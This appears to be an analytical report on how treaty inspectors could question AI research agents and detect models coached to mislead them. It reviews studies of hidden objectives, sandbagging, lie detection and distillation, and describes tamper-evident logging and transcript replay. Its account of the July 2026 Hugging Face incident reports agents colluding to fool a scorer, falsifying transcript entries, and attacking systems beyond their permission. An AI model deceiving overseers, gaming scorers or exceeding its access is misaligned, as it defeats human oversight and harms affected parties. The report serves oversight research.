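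| Probes | Train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise falsehoods | The weights, or a lab that runs the classifier for them |
| Distillation | Train an earlier version of the model to imitate the suspect one, then question the imitator | Many outputs of the suspect model and the weights of the earlier version |

Public chat services often don't offer control over the exact text, but a lab could grant it without handing over any weights.

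### Getting a known kind of secret

The simplest experiments give a model one secret and then try to extract it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word. Another followed an instruction that appeared in its prompt only in encoded form. A third had learned in training whether its users were men or women, and tailored its advice accordingly. A smaller AI model, acting as the auditor, then had to guess the secret using one method at a time.

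When the auditor could only ask directly, the models mostly refused to answer or denied having a secret. The auditor did best by prefilling the model's reply or having the model write the user's next message. Both methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with the coded instruction and with the user's gender, although guessing at random would get the gender right half the time. Both largely failed with the secret word because training had suppressed that particular English word, and asking for it in another language helped. Reading the models' internal activity also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. A model can refuse a direct question without the secret becoming active inside it, which leaves little to read.

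The coded instruction matters most to an inspector because she can read an ordinary transcript herself. If an order to keep the new rule out of the shared code is in a form she can't read, the model may be the only witness that can interpret it. Like an inspector asking about optimizers, the auditor in the experiment knew what kind of secret to look for. But the models were small, each had learned its secret in a single round of training, and prefilled answers can contain invented details, as Li and colleagues found with Claude.

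### Searching without knowing what is hidden

An inspector who suspects coaching but doesn't know its subject has a harder task. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave this task to four teams who did not know what was wrong with the model. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained. Researchers fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 made-up biases of the automated scoring systems that companies use in training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where it is unsuitable. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, and it developed a general drive to please the scoring system. They also trained it to hide this aim, for instance by inventing other reasons for adding chocolate.

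Three of the four teams found the hidden aim. This is the most encouraging result in the literature, but the test used only one model, which did have a hidden aim, so it can't show how often the same teams would have reported one in a model that had none.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Using two ways of teaching each behaviour and two strengths of training against admitting it, they made 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, so a successful run could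 still leave an inspector with nine false leads.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, in which another AI model wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that read or changed the suspect model's internals helped with some of the easier models but never matched the best conversational tools. One of the internal tools, which pushed the model's activity towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3 percent because the models began to admit to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued them.

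Success rates differed widely between models. Averaged over all tools, 51.3 percent of runs succeeded against models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against admission. The rate fell to 22.2 percent for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training. On this harder group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A lab that wanted to hide something would try to make its models resemble the harder group.

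One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles coaching. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, much as a coached model might treat inspectors differently from staff. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that read the model's internals helped. When the investigator could have the model write many user messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator tested how it treated them. The investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, though only with models that had the weaker training against admission. An inspector could use the same method to see whether a model invents users who introduce themselves as inspectors.

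Examiners did worse in the experiment that most resembled a dishonest lab. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at AISI studied models that hide what they can do on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. To mislead the examiners, the team gave the three honest models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team, which had not helped prepare the models, had 160 person-hours to work out which ones were sandbagging.

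The examiners classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly accused all three honest models. Reading transcripts and prompting the models helped little, because the underperformers' wrong answers looked like a weaker model's mistakes, while the honest models' habits looked suspicious. Probes correctly identified one underperformer, but they also responded to the odd habits. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the examiners found the underperformer they had missed, which brought them to two out of five.

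Taylor and colleagues say their setup represents a malicious developer that wants to fool evaluators, which is the case an inspector has to fear. They also warn that results from one team of examiners and a handful of models can't establish general detection rates. The models were hiding abilities, not denying that an event had happened.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every underperforming model. An inspector can't do the same with a question like "what did you do on the third day?" because she would already need to know the correct answer. Training on tasks where the models weren't underperforming did not help, which suggests that training a model to be honest on one subject may not make it honest on another.

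### Detecting single lies

Inspectors could instead check one answer at a time for whether the model believes it, and the model itself can be the judge. Wang and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried this on five kinds of dishonest model, including the one that favors chocolate. They scored a detector by the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful answer, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Quoting an answer back to the same model in a new conversation and asking whether it contained a falsehood scored 0.82 on average. The score rose to 0.88 when they first trained the model on unrelated examples of honesty and added a prompt that called for honesty.

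Teaching these models to lie did not teach them to defend the lie in a different conversation. But as the researchers point out, nobody had tried hard to teach them that. A lab that expected inspectors might try.

The same training made the models more honest in the first place. Across the five settings, the share of honest answers rose from 27 to 52 percent with the training, and to 65 percent with the training and the prompt together. It reached roughly 80 percent in the setting that copied the coded instruction from Cywiński and colleagues. The chocolate model gave honest answers about its aim less often, 10 percent of the time with prompts alone and 36 percent with training alone. But asking it four times with a good prompt, which takes little effort and needs only conversation, did about as well as asking the best trained version once.

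Methods that read a model's internals have a mixed record. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* tested a probe on models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. The researchers built the probe using only the question "are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with yes and once with no, and it flagged the planted misbehaviour across several models and triggers. They left open whether it would catch deception that nobody had planted. Wang and colleagues later got poor first results with probes in two of their settings and dropped the approach.

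Detectors trained on one kind of lie often miss others. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled answers from open models in 12 situations that can lead a model to lie, and fine-tuned models to report whether they had lied. The detectors' score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors trained on other lies were almost useless for detecting deliberate underperformance. An inspector who trained a detector on lies about recalled painkillers would have little reason to trust it on lies about optimizers.

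Larger models needed no such training. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when asked directly, and models of every size did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. An inspector should therefore present a model's answer to it as another AI's. But in these tests the pressure to lie came from the situation, and the models had not been trained to keep up the lie.

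The labels behind such scores are also unreliable. Hopkins and colleagues rechecked theirs with a stronger model, and about a quarter changed. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that many earlier results are hard to interpret because the models may not have believed the opposite of what they said. Their post on the study, *did you lie*, covers seven families of trained models and finds only limited evidence of a hidden belief in most of them. A model trained to call the sky green may believe it is, or may repeat the phrase as a reflex. Similarly, a lab's model could learn from its training that new update rules are ordinary tuning, and a lie detector would then find nothing when the model gave an inspector a false answer.

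Publishing a lie detector would weaken it, because labs could then train models against it. The FAR.AI talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* explains that this carries the same risk of evasion as training against a monitor. Inspectors would have to keep their detectors away from the labs, which is difficult if a detector has to run on the lab's own chips.

### Questioning an imitation

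If the suspect model conceals too well, inspectors could question a copy that has learned the secret but is worse at hiding it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested this with the models from AuditBench. They collected a model's replies to ordinary chat requests, such as for advice or a summary, and trained another model, the *student*, to imitate them, which is called *distillation*. They then asked the student 50 questions like "What makes you different from other AI assistants?"

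The students confessed much more often than the originals. The average rose from about 4 to 16 percent with a neutral system prompt, from 7 to 40 with a prompt asking for honesty, and from 22 to 65 with the most direct prompt. The students' figures are on the high side because the researchers saved many versions of each student during training and counted the one that confessed most. They argue that a real examiner would do the same, and that their results hold up under other ways of counting. To test whether the extra confessions were useful, they gave three random answers to an AI auditor that didn't know the behaviour. It named at least the right topic for 78 percent of the students' sets of answers and 38 percent of the originals'.

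The method rarely produced false confessions. When the researchers distilled a model with nothing to hide, the student falsely confessed at most 1.5 percent of the time for each of 12 of the 14 behaviours. The rate was 16.5 percent for each of the other two, self-promotion and seeking emotional attachment, but an untrained student already made such claims when pressed to name a goal.

In two variations, most of the benefit disappeared. A much smaller student built on a different base model confessed 18 percent of the time under the most direct prompt, less often than the original. Students of models with the stronger training against admission reached only 7 percent, up from 0.3 percent. The researchers suspect that this training left the models with less knowledge of their own behaviour to pass on, but they can't rule out that it taught the models to conceal that knowledge better.

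Because of the first result, they now recommend distilling a suspect model into an earlier version of itself, saved before the last stages of training. Inspectors would need the lab to hand over that version. The researchers worked only with models that don't reason in writing before they answer, none of which can recognise an audit and outwit it. Like the introspection adapters, the method reveals only dispositions, so questioning a student can't establish what happened on the third day.

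### A case outside the laboratory

Researchers planted the secrets in all these models, but Chinese developers have made models that conceal real facts. Qwen and DeepSeek, for example, refuse, deflect or answer falsely when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, the religious movement Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier studies of this censorship. According to its summary, one found that DeepSeek-R1 suppresses or rewrites its reasoning on sensitive topics before it answers. Another found refusals in line with the Communist Party's positions even in versions that others had tried to uncensor.

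Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions on such topics. They used an uncensored American model to compile more than 1,500 facts that a complete set of answers would mention, and checked the facts with a second one. They then put each question to two Qwen models ten times. The smaller model revealed 26 percent of the facts before fine-tuning and 73 percent after fine-tuning on general examples of honesty unrelated to China. The training data contained none of the facts, so the model must have known them already.

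Two methods that need no access to the weights also did well. One put 16 general-knowledge questions with truthful answers before the sensitive question. Even random earlier conversations helped, so the method may work mainly by weakening a habit that the developers trained in short exchanges. The other method dropped the chat format and had the model continue a text in which a censored Chinese AI gives its answer and an unbiased AI then gives a better one. Both methods also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which had previously scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. Having the model write the user's next message, which had worked well on planted secrets, made both Qwen models less honest.

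In lie detection tests, a censored model spotted falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did when the researchers presented its own answers as another model's. But when they asked the smaller Qwen model directly whether its last response had been inaccurate, it said yes more often for true responses than for false ones.

This is the best evidence that outsiders can get past a developer's own training, even when the developer had years and ample resources. But the researchers' task was easier than an inspector's would be. They favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions the models always refused. They could also check the answers against a list of correct facts, which an inspector would not have. The developers had trained the models for ordinary users and had no reason to expect elicitation, and the researchers suggest that the censorship may be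 fairly weak. Even so, no method removed all the false answers.

### What coaching costs the lab

Coaching a model takes little computing power, which weakens one part of the reply from defenders of questioning, that coaching requires people and computing power and leaves traces. Cywiński and colleagues used about 500 examples, mixed into ordinary chat data, to teach a model to act on its users' gender and deny knowing it. Sheshadri and colleagues used 6,000 conversations for each behaviour they taught by example. A large lab runs thousands of jobs, so monitors who watch for big training runs would miss one of this size.

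The people needed to coach a model are more of an obstacle for the lab. They have to decide what the model should conceal, prepare the examples and test whether its denials hold up, and any of them could talk to inspectors or a whistleblower office. The lab could give most of this work to research agents, but those agents would have transcripts too, and the lab would then need to coach them to hide their part in it.

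A lab's training records may be the best evidence that it taught a model to hide violations. Training examples in which a model falsely denies restricted research have no innocent explanation. But every lab will also have examples that teach models to protect trade secrets, which is legitimate. An agreement would therefore need a clear rule that a model may openly decline to answer but may not give a false answer. An inspector can see a refusal, report it and raise it with the lab's managers.

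Timing also makes coaching harder for the lab. Further training changes the weights, so a model coached after the optimizer work is no longer the model that did it, and inspectors who can compare weights will notice. If the lab coaches the model beforehand, it has to guess what inspectors will ask months later, and the model will also deny things to staff unless it can tell who is asking.

Labs also save versions of a model as they train it, so inspectors could give the same transcript to an early version and a late one and ask both about the third day. If the early version quotes the new update rule and the late one answers that the agent only adjusted settings, the lab should explain what changed between them. The AuditBench models that learned their behaviour from documents readily described it until the researchers trained them not to. Those that learned it from examples rarely did so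 even before that training, so the comparison would not always work. In the distillation experiment, Prasanna and colleagues saw some student models admit to the behaviour more and more during training and then less again, perhaps because they learned the behaviour faster than they learned to hide it. A lab could delete its early versions, but this would be a breach if an agreement required the lab to keep them.

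An agreement could make coaching, meaning training or instructing a model to mislead inspectors, a violation in its own right. Inspectors could then prove a violation without proving that the optimizer experiment took place. But the examiners in the sandbagging game accused every honest model, and a false accusation between rival governments could end the agreement. A finding of coaching should therefore be based on training files, prompts and staff messages, and a lie detector result should at most be a reason to look for them.

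### Requiring candour

An agreement could require models to be honest, rather than rely on inspectors to detect coached ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could agree on principles that AI systems must follow, such as refusing to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for the systems of their time after a few years of serious research, but perhaps extremely hard for much more capable ones, because that would amount to solving the problem of making AI do what people intend. The principles could also require a research agent to answer an authorised inspector truthfully about its tasks, instructions and actions, or to say openly that it declines.

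A written principle is of little use unless inspectors can check that the lab trained the model to follow it. Scher and Thiergart propose a way to confirm that a data centre's chips did the work their owner declared, in which a verifier repeats part of that work in a data centre both sides trust. The method could also be used to check the training that shapes a model's behaviour. The lab would declare its data and code for that stage and save versions of the model along the way. The verifier would pick a few stretches of training at random, repeat each from the saved version at its start, and check whether the result matches the next saved version, which it would not if the stretch included hidden coaching.

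The first weakness is the need for a trusted data centre, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to arrange between rival states. Repeating only some stretches of training could also miss a short burst of coaching. Inspectors would also have to judge the declared data, which may look harmless when it isn't. Prasanna and colleagues removed every training example in which their grader could see the hidden behaviour, and the student models learned the behaviour just as well. If a trait can pass through innocent-looking text, reading the text can't rule out coaching, although it would catch crude cases.

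*Treaty-Following AI*, a long article on the law-ai.org site, takes the idea furthest. Its agents would loyally follow their users' instructions but refuse any action that breaks a designated treaty, using the treaty's text as their reference. This would help an inspection regime because an agent that had received the agreement would have refused to write the new update rule, leaving no violation for the inspector to ask about. The article lists uncontrollably rapid automated AI research among the things states might limit in this way. To show that the idea is plausible, it points to the written constitutions and specifications that companies already use to shape their models.

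It also proposes a legal change that would attribute the actions of a state's treaty-following agents to the state under the international rules on state responsibility. If the same applied to the agents' answers, a false denial to an inspector would be a false statement by the government, which would give a duty of candour some force.

The article acknowledges that its plan works only if technical, legal and political hurdles are overcome, and that agents would have to interpret treaties properly, which is hard even for lawyers. It covers agents that states deploy, not those of private companies, where most AI research now happens. It also focuses more on what agents do than on what they must disclose. Most important, a state that promises treaty-following agents has to prove that they follow the treaty, but a lab could train a model to obey it everywhere except on one project. This is the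 same problem as coaching an agent for an interview, except that it happens during training.

Candour would probably be easier to train and check than full obedience to the agreement. Refusing prohibited work requires an agent to understand the agreement and judge borderline cases as the technical body would, while being candid only requires it to describe what it did. Work by Li and colleagues and by Anthropic provides fairly good evidence that models can learn to admit things. Inspectors could also test an agent's candour by asking questions whose answers they already know from the logs.

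A duty of candour would have to specify whom the model must answer. A model that tells the truth to anyone who claims to be an inspector would reveal the lab's trade secrets to any spy who made that claim. If the model asks for proof first, the lab could make a real inspector look like an impostor, because it controls most of what the model sees. The technical body would need a way to identify its inspectors to the model that the lab can neither forge nor block.

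## Checking answers against the lab's logs

Inspectors who can't tell a coached model from an honest one can still compare its answers with records. If the optimizer agent says it only adjusted settings, but the lab's code history contains a new update rule from the third day, the inspector can see the conflict without judging the agent's honesty. But the lab writes and stores nearly all of the records she would use, so she also has to know how far she can trust them.

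### What each record can test

| Record | Claims it can test | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | What the agent was told, what it did, what results it saw | Events outside the agent's context, and text that the software discarded |
| System prompts and staff messages | Whether anyone ordered the agent to hide something, and what the work was for | Spoken instructions and private phones |
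| Job records | How many training jobs ran, when, on how many chips, and which ones crashed | What a job computed, if its name and settings are misleading |
| Code history | Whether a new update rule existed, and from what date | Code that nobody saved to shared storage |
| Chip use | Whether the lab did about as much computing as it logged | What the computing was for, and small runs |

Agreement between an answer and a record is evidence only if the two are independent. A new instance of the agent that has just read the transcript will agree with it, whether or not the transcript is true. The inspector should compare the agent's answers with records the agent has not seen, such as the list kept by the cluster's scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to chips). If the agent counts nine training jobs on the third day and the scheduler's list shows twelve, then either the agent's software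 lost three entries or someone removed them.

### Unaltered, complete and from the right model

Before an inspector relies on a log, she needs to know that nobody has altered it, that nothing is missing from it, and that the model she is questioning produced it. A lab can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third. It could delete the lines about the new rule from a saved transcript. It could alter no transcripts but never log the session in which the agent wrote the rule. Or it could keep complete, unaltered logs but present a model that it has trained further since.

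The completeness of a log matters most when the agent denies a violation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that no signature can establish that a log is complete. Suppose two labs hand over identical signed logs. One did only what the log shows, while the other also ran a prohibited experiment and never logged it. No test of the logs can tell the labs apart. The inspector can refute a denial with one genuine entry for an action that is not on the full list of what the agent was allowed to do. To support a denial, she needs records from an independent source that would have shown a violation if there had been one.

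### The investigation at OpenAI

The outside inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest anyone has come to such an inspection. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents given those tasks began to share ideas on the message board for fooling the scoring program. About 700 agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, mostly to learn how that program worked.

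*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, describes what Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt could establish about the attack in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Both are nonprofits that study AI safety.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they point out. They took no payment but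 used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth but could not question the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable safety measure for a model that had just broken into another company, but it left the inquiry to work from logs and human witnesses without the main AI witness. A treaty that only required labs to keep a model's weights would still allow them to make the model unavailable for questioning.

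#### How much the transcripts covered

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators checked the transcripts against the agents' message board. The agents had built the board on a server that supplied software packages, and OpenAI had copied its contents, including more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the first set of transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the activity.

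For the last visit, OpenAI ran one simple search for every agent that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more only to an agent. They concluded that agents in their set had written well over 95 percent of the messages. Because many transcripts lacked short stretches or ended early, the set captured only a bit over 90 percent of the activity.

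This check worked because the two records came from different systems. If OpenAI had left out a transcript, that agent's messages would still have been on the board. An inspector could do the same by drawing random jobs from the scheduler's list and asking for the transcript in which an agent submitted each one. The method can't find work that is missing from both records, and it only detects large gaps. If one message in a sample of 100 is untraced, the share of untraced messages on the whole board could still be as high as about 5 percent.

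#### False entries

The agents had put false entries in some of the transcripts. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they worked together on ways to falsify the record of their actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, some tool calls did not happen as recorded.

All the cases of falsification the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good falsification would be hard to find, and their automated search missed at least one agent they knew had falsified entries. Some agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries, apparently without success. The investigators learned of the false entries only on their third visit, so the two-day inquiry OpenAI originally planned would have missed them.

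The agents apparently wanted to fool the scorer, and OpenAI had apparently not set up the check they feared, but the record was still false. A lab could therefore hand over false log entries in good faith.

The case also shows that an agent's honest answer can be false and still match its transcript. OpenAI's systems sometimes reset an agent's working environment, which returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript but left its messages on the board. One agent noted in its chain of thought that it was seeing messages it had written but didn't remember sending. If an inspector had asked this agent whether it sent them, it could honestly have said no, and its transcript would have matched that answer.

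#### Who read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

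The reading agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had given it a harmless-sounding description. The agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too alarming, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

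GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. When the investigators used it to read those agents' transcripts, they were in effect relying on a kind of witness that an inspector might question, a new instance of the model given the saved transcript. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they doubt that they would have caught every lie, and they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

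#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's own report, published the same day, also covers the two months before the attack and includes several warnings that did not stop the tests. On 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, and decided to let the run continue. After the server failed on 4 July, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it and took it offline. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the message board existed or why it mattered.

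Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If an inspector had asked OpenAI's managers on 17 July whether the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, they could have said no in good faith, even though transcripts on the company's servers showed otherwise.

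Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt that the agents received. Wijk and colleagues describe it only as a standard task with an instruction to use one particular flaw. They add that agents may also have treated requests from other agents on the board as instructions. An inspector would first ask a research agent what it was told to do, and in this case the public still doesn't have a full answer.

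#### Criticism of the terms

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the investigators could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices. Cotra said their view of the incident changed a lot over the six days, and they did not learn until the last day how the agents had organised themselves. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, said the inquiry covered a small part of the events and perhaps not the most important. He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure was probably a better indication of how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argued that AI companies could open their systems to outsiders, since nuclear and aviation companies do so despite their own concerns about intellectual property. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent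 and that it would use the experience to better support future investigations.

The investigators praised OpenAI for being forthcoming and for agreeing to share broader data. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would have less reason for this concern, because they would not need an invitation.

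Four weeks before the report, METR had published a list of the access such inquiries need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside researchers should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour, read complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. In more thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed staff and eventually received a nearly complete set of transcripts, but they could not run the main model, and the agreement excluded questions about training.

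In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations for longer assessments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and can choose which staff they speak to. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

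Under Apollo's terms, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Inspectors could sensibly require independent evidence for an AI system's answers too, but a treaty shouldn't let the inspected company decide which answers to confirm.

### Making logs hard to alter

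An agreement could require labs to keep logs that are better suited to inspection than OpenAI's were. The simplest measure is a commitment, which uses a *hash function* to turn a file of any length into a short code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, so if a lab sends the technical body a transcript's code on the day the agent finishes, it can't swap the transcript for another one later.

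For a log that grows all the time, the software can chain the entries. Write *e*ₙ for the *n*th entry, *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of text. The code after entry *n* is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ).

Each code depends on all the earlier entries. If the lab sends the latest code to the technical body every hour and later deletes an entry from the third day, every later code changes and the log no longer matches the codes the technical body holds. With a related method, the *Merkle tree*, software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one code remains. The lab can then reveal a single entry among a million and prove that it belongs to the log by supplying about 20 other codes, while keeping the other entries secret. The software should also add a random number to each entry, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry such as "job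 crashed" and check the guess against its code.

These techniques are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. It also notes that Certificate Transparency applies them at internet scale, in public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) adds signatures and citations to these techniques to work out which agents caused an accident. Du and Chen designed the system mainly for robots in factories and warehouses. Each agent signs its messages and lists the codes of the earlier messages it is acting on. If the agent that wrote the new update rule cites an instruction from the coordinating agent, inspectors can tell whether that instruction is missing. Missing evidence makes the verdict less certain, but it never clears anyone.

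The guarantees rest on three assumptions, none of which an inspector could take for granted. First, the auditor must be able to rerun the system exactly. Second, all influence between agents must pass through the recorded channel, but OpenAI's agents communicated through a package server not intended for that. Third, nobody may steal a signing key, since a stolen key would let someone else sign an agent's messages. In a lab, the company would probably hold all its agents' keys, so it could sign any message in their names. With commitments, it would still have to invent false messages before the next code was due, rather than after it learned of an inspection.

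Hash-chained logs can still omit events or contain false entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) guarantees the integrity of the events it records, but explicitly does not aim to ensure that every event is recorded. In an experiment described in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a hash chain over a log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all of them. A hash chain protects a false entry just as well as a true one, which matters after the events at OpenAI.

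Inspectors should therefore ask for a recorder that the agent can't reach, for example on the servers that run its tools. This would protect the logs from the agent but not from the lab, which also runs those servers. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log an operator runs for itself may show tampering, but others still have to trust the operator. To avoid relying on the lab, the technical body would need to run some recorders itself, such as the network taps that Baker and colleagues propose.

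### Replaying a transcript

A lab with enough warning could have a model write a false but plausible transcript and commit to it on time. Replay makes this harder. Inspectors load the weights that supposedly produced the transcript, give the model the logged input and check whether it produces the logged output.

Rerunning a model may not reproduce a logged answer exactly, even if the lab recorded the random choices. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software uses these probabilities to pick one at random. If the lab logs the *seed*, the number that starts the random sequence, the software can repeat that sequence. But the probabilities can change slightly between runs. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. On most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly different from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A busy server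 processes many requests together, and the mix of requests affects the order of the sums. Occasionally two tokens are so nearly tied that the tiny difference changes which one the software picks, and the rest of the text may then be different too.

Du and Chen get exact replays only when the weights and software are fixed and replays run one at a time on an otherwise idle server. When this isn't possible, their system repeats the replay several times and reports a statistical result and a score for how closely the new run follows the recorded one. Labs are unlikely to run thousands of research agents one at a time, so inspectors would usually have to rely on statistical results.

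They can get much better statistics by not letting the replay drift. At each position *t*, the inspectors give the model the logged text up to that point, let it pick the next token with the logged seed, and compare its pick *y*ₜ with the logged token *x*ₜ. Over *n* tokens, the match rate is

*m* = (number of positions where *y*ₜ = *x*ₜ) / *n*.

A mismatch no longer affects later positions, because the model always continues from the logged text. A genuine transcript should match almost everywhere, except at a few positions where the model's top choices were nearly tied. Edited text or text from another model should produce mismatches where there was no near-tie. Inspectors should give little weight to matches on tokens that almost any model would pick, such as the second half of a common word. Checking also takes less computing time than the original work, because a model can process existing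 text much faster than it can write it.

Replay checks only the model's words. If a tool returned a false result and the agent responded to it, a replay would reproduce that response, so it would not have exposed the false entries in OpenAI's case. To check the result, inspectors would have to run the command again or look for the job in the scheduler's records. Replay also wouldn't reveal that a lab had given the same model a harmless task and kept that transcript in place of the real one, or that a session had never been logged.

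Replaying a transcript also requires running the model. A lab won't give its weights to a rival state's inspectors, and inspectors can't rely on a replay run on a machine the lab controls. The two sides would need hardware that both trust, as they would for checking how a lab trained a model. In OpenAI's case, the investigators couldn't replay the main model's transcripts because they couldn't run the model.

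### Which model is answering

Commitments can also help establish whether the interviewed model is the one that did the work. The lab would hash each model's weights when it first uses the model, send the hash to the technical body, and include it in every transcript. Coaching the model afterwards through further training would change the weights and therefore the hash. Replaying random parts of the transcripts would then show whether those weights produced them.

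The inspector also needs to know that the weights with the right code are the ones answering her questions. If she can't watch the lab load them, she can run a statistical test, asking the interviewed model and a trusted copy the same questions many times and comparing how often each gives a particular answer. Suppose one model completes a sentence with "blue" 30 percent of the time and the other does 50 percent of the time. With about 90 answers from each, she would detect the difference about four times in five, and would wrongly suspect two identical models about one time in twenty. With a few hundred different questions, she could detect much smaller differences.

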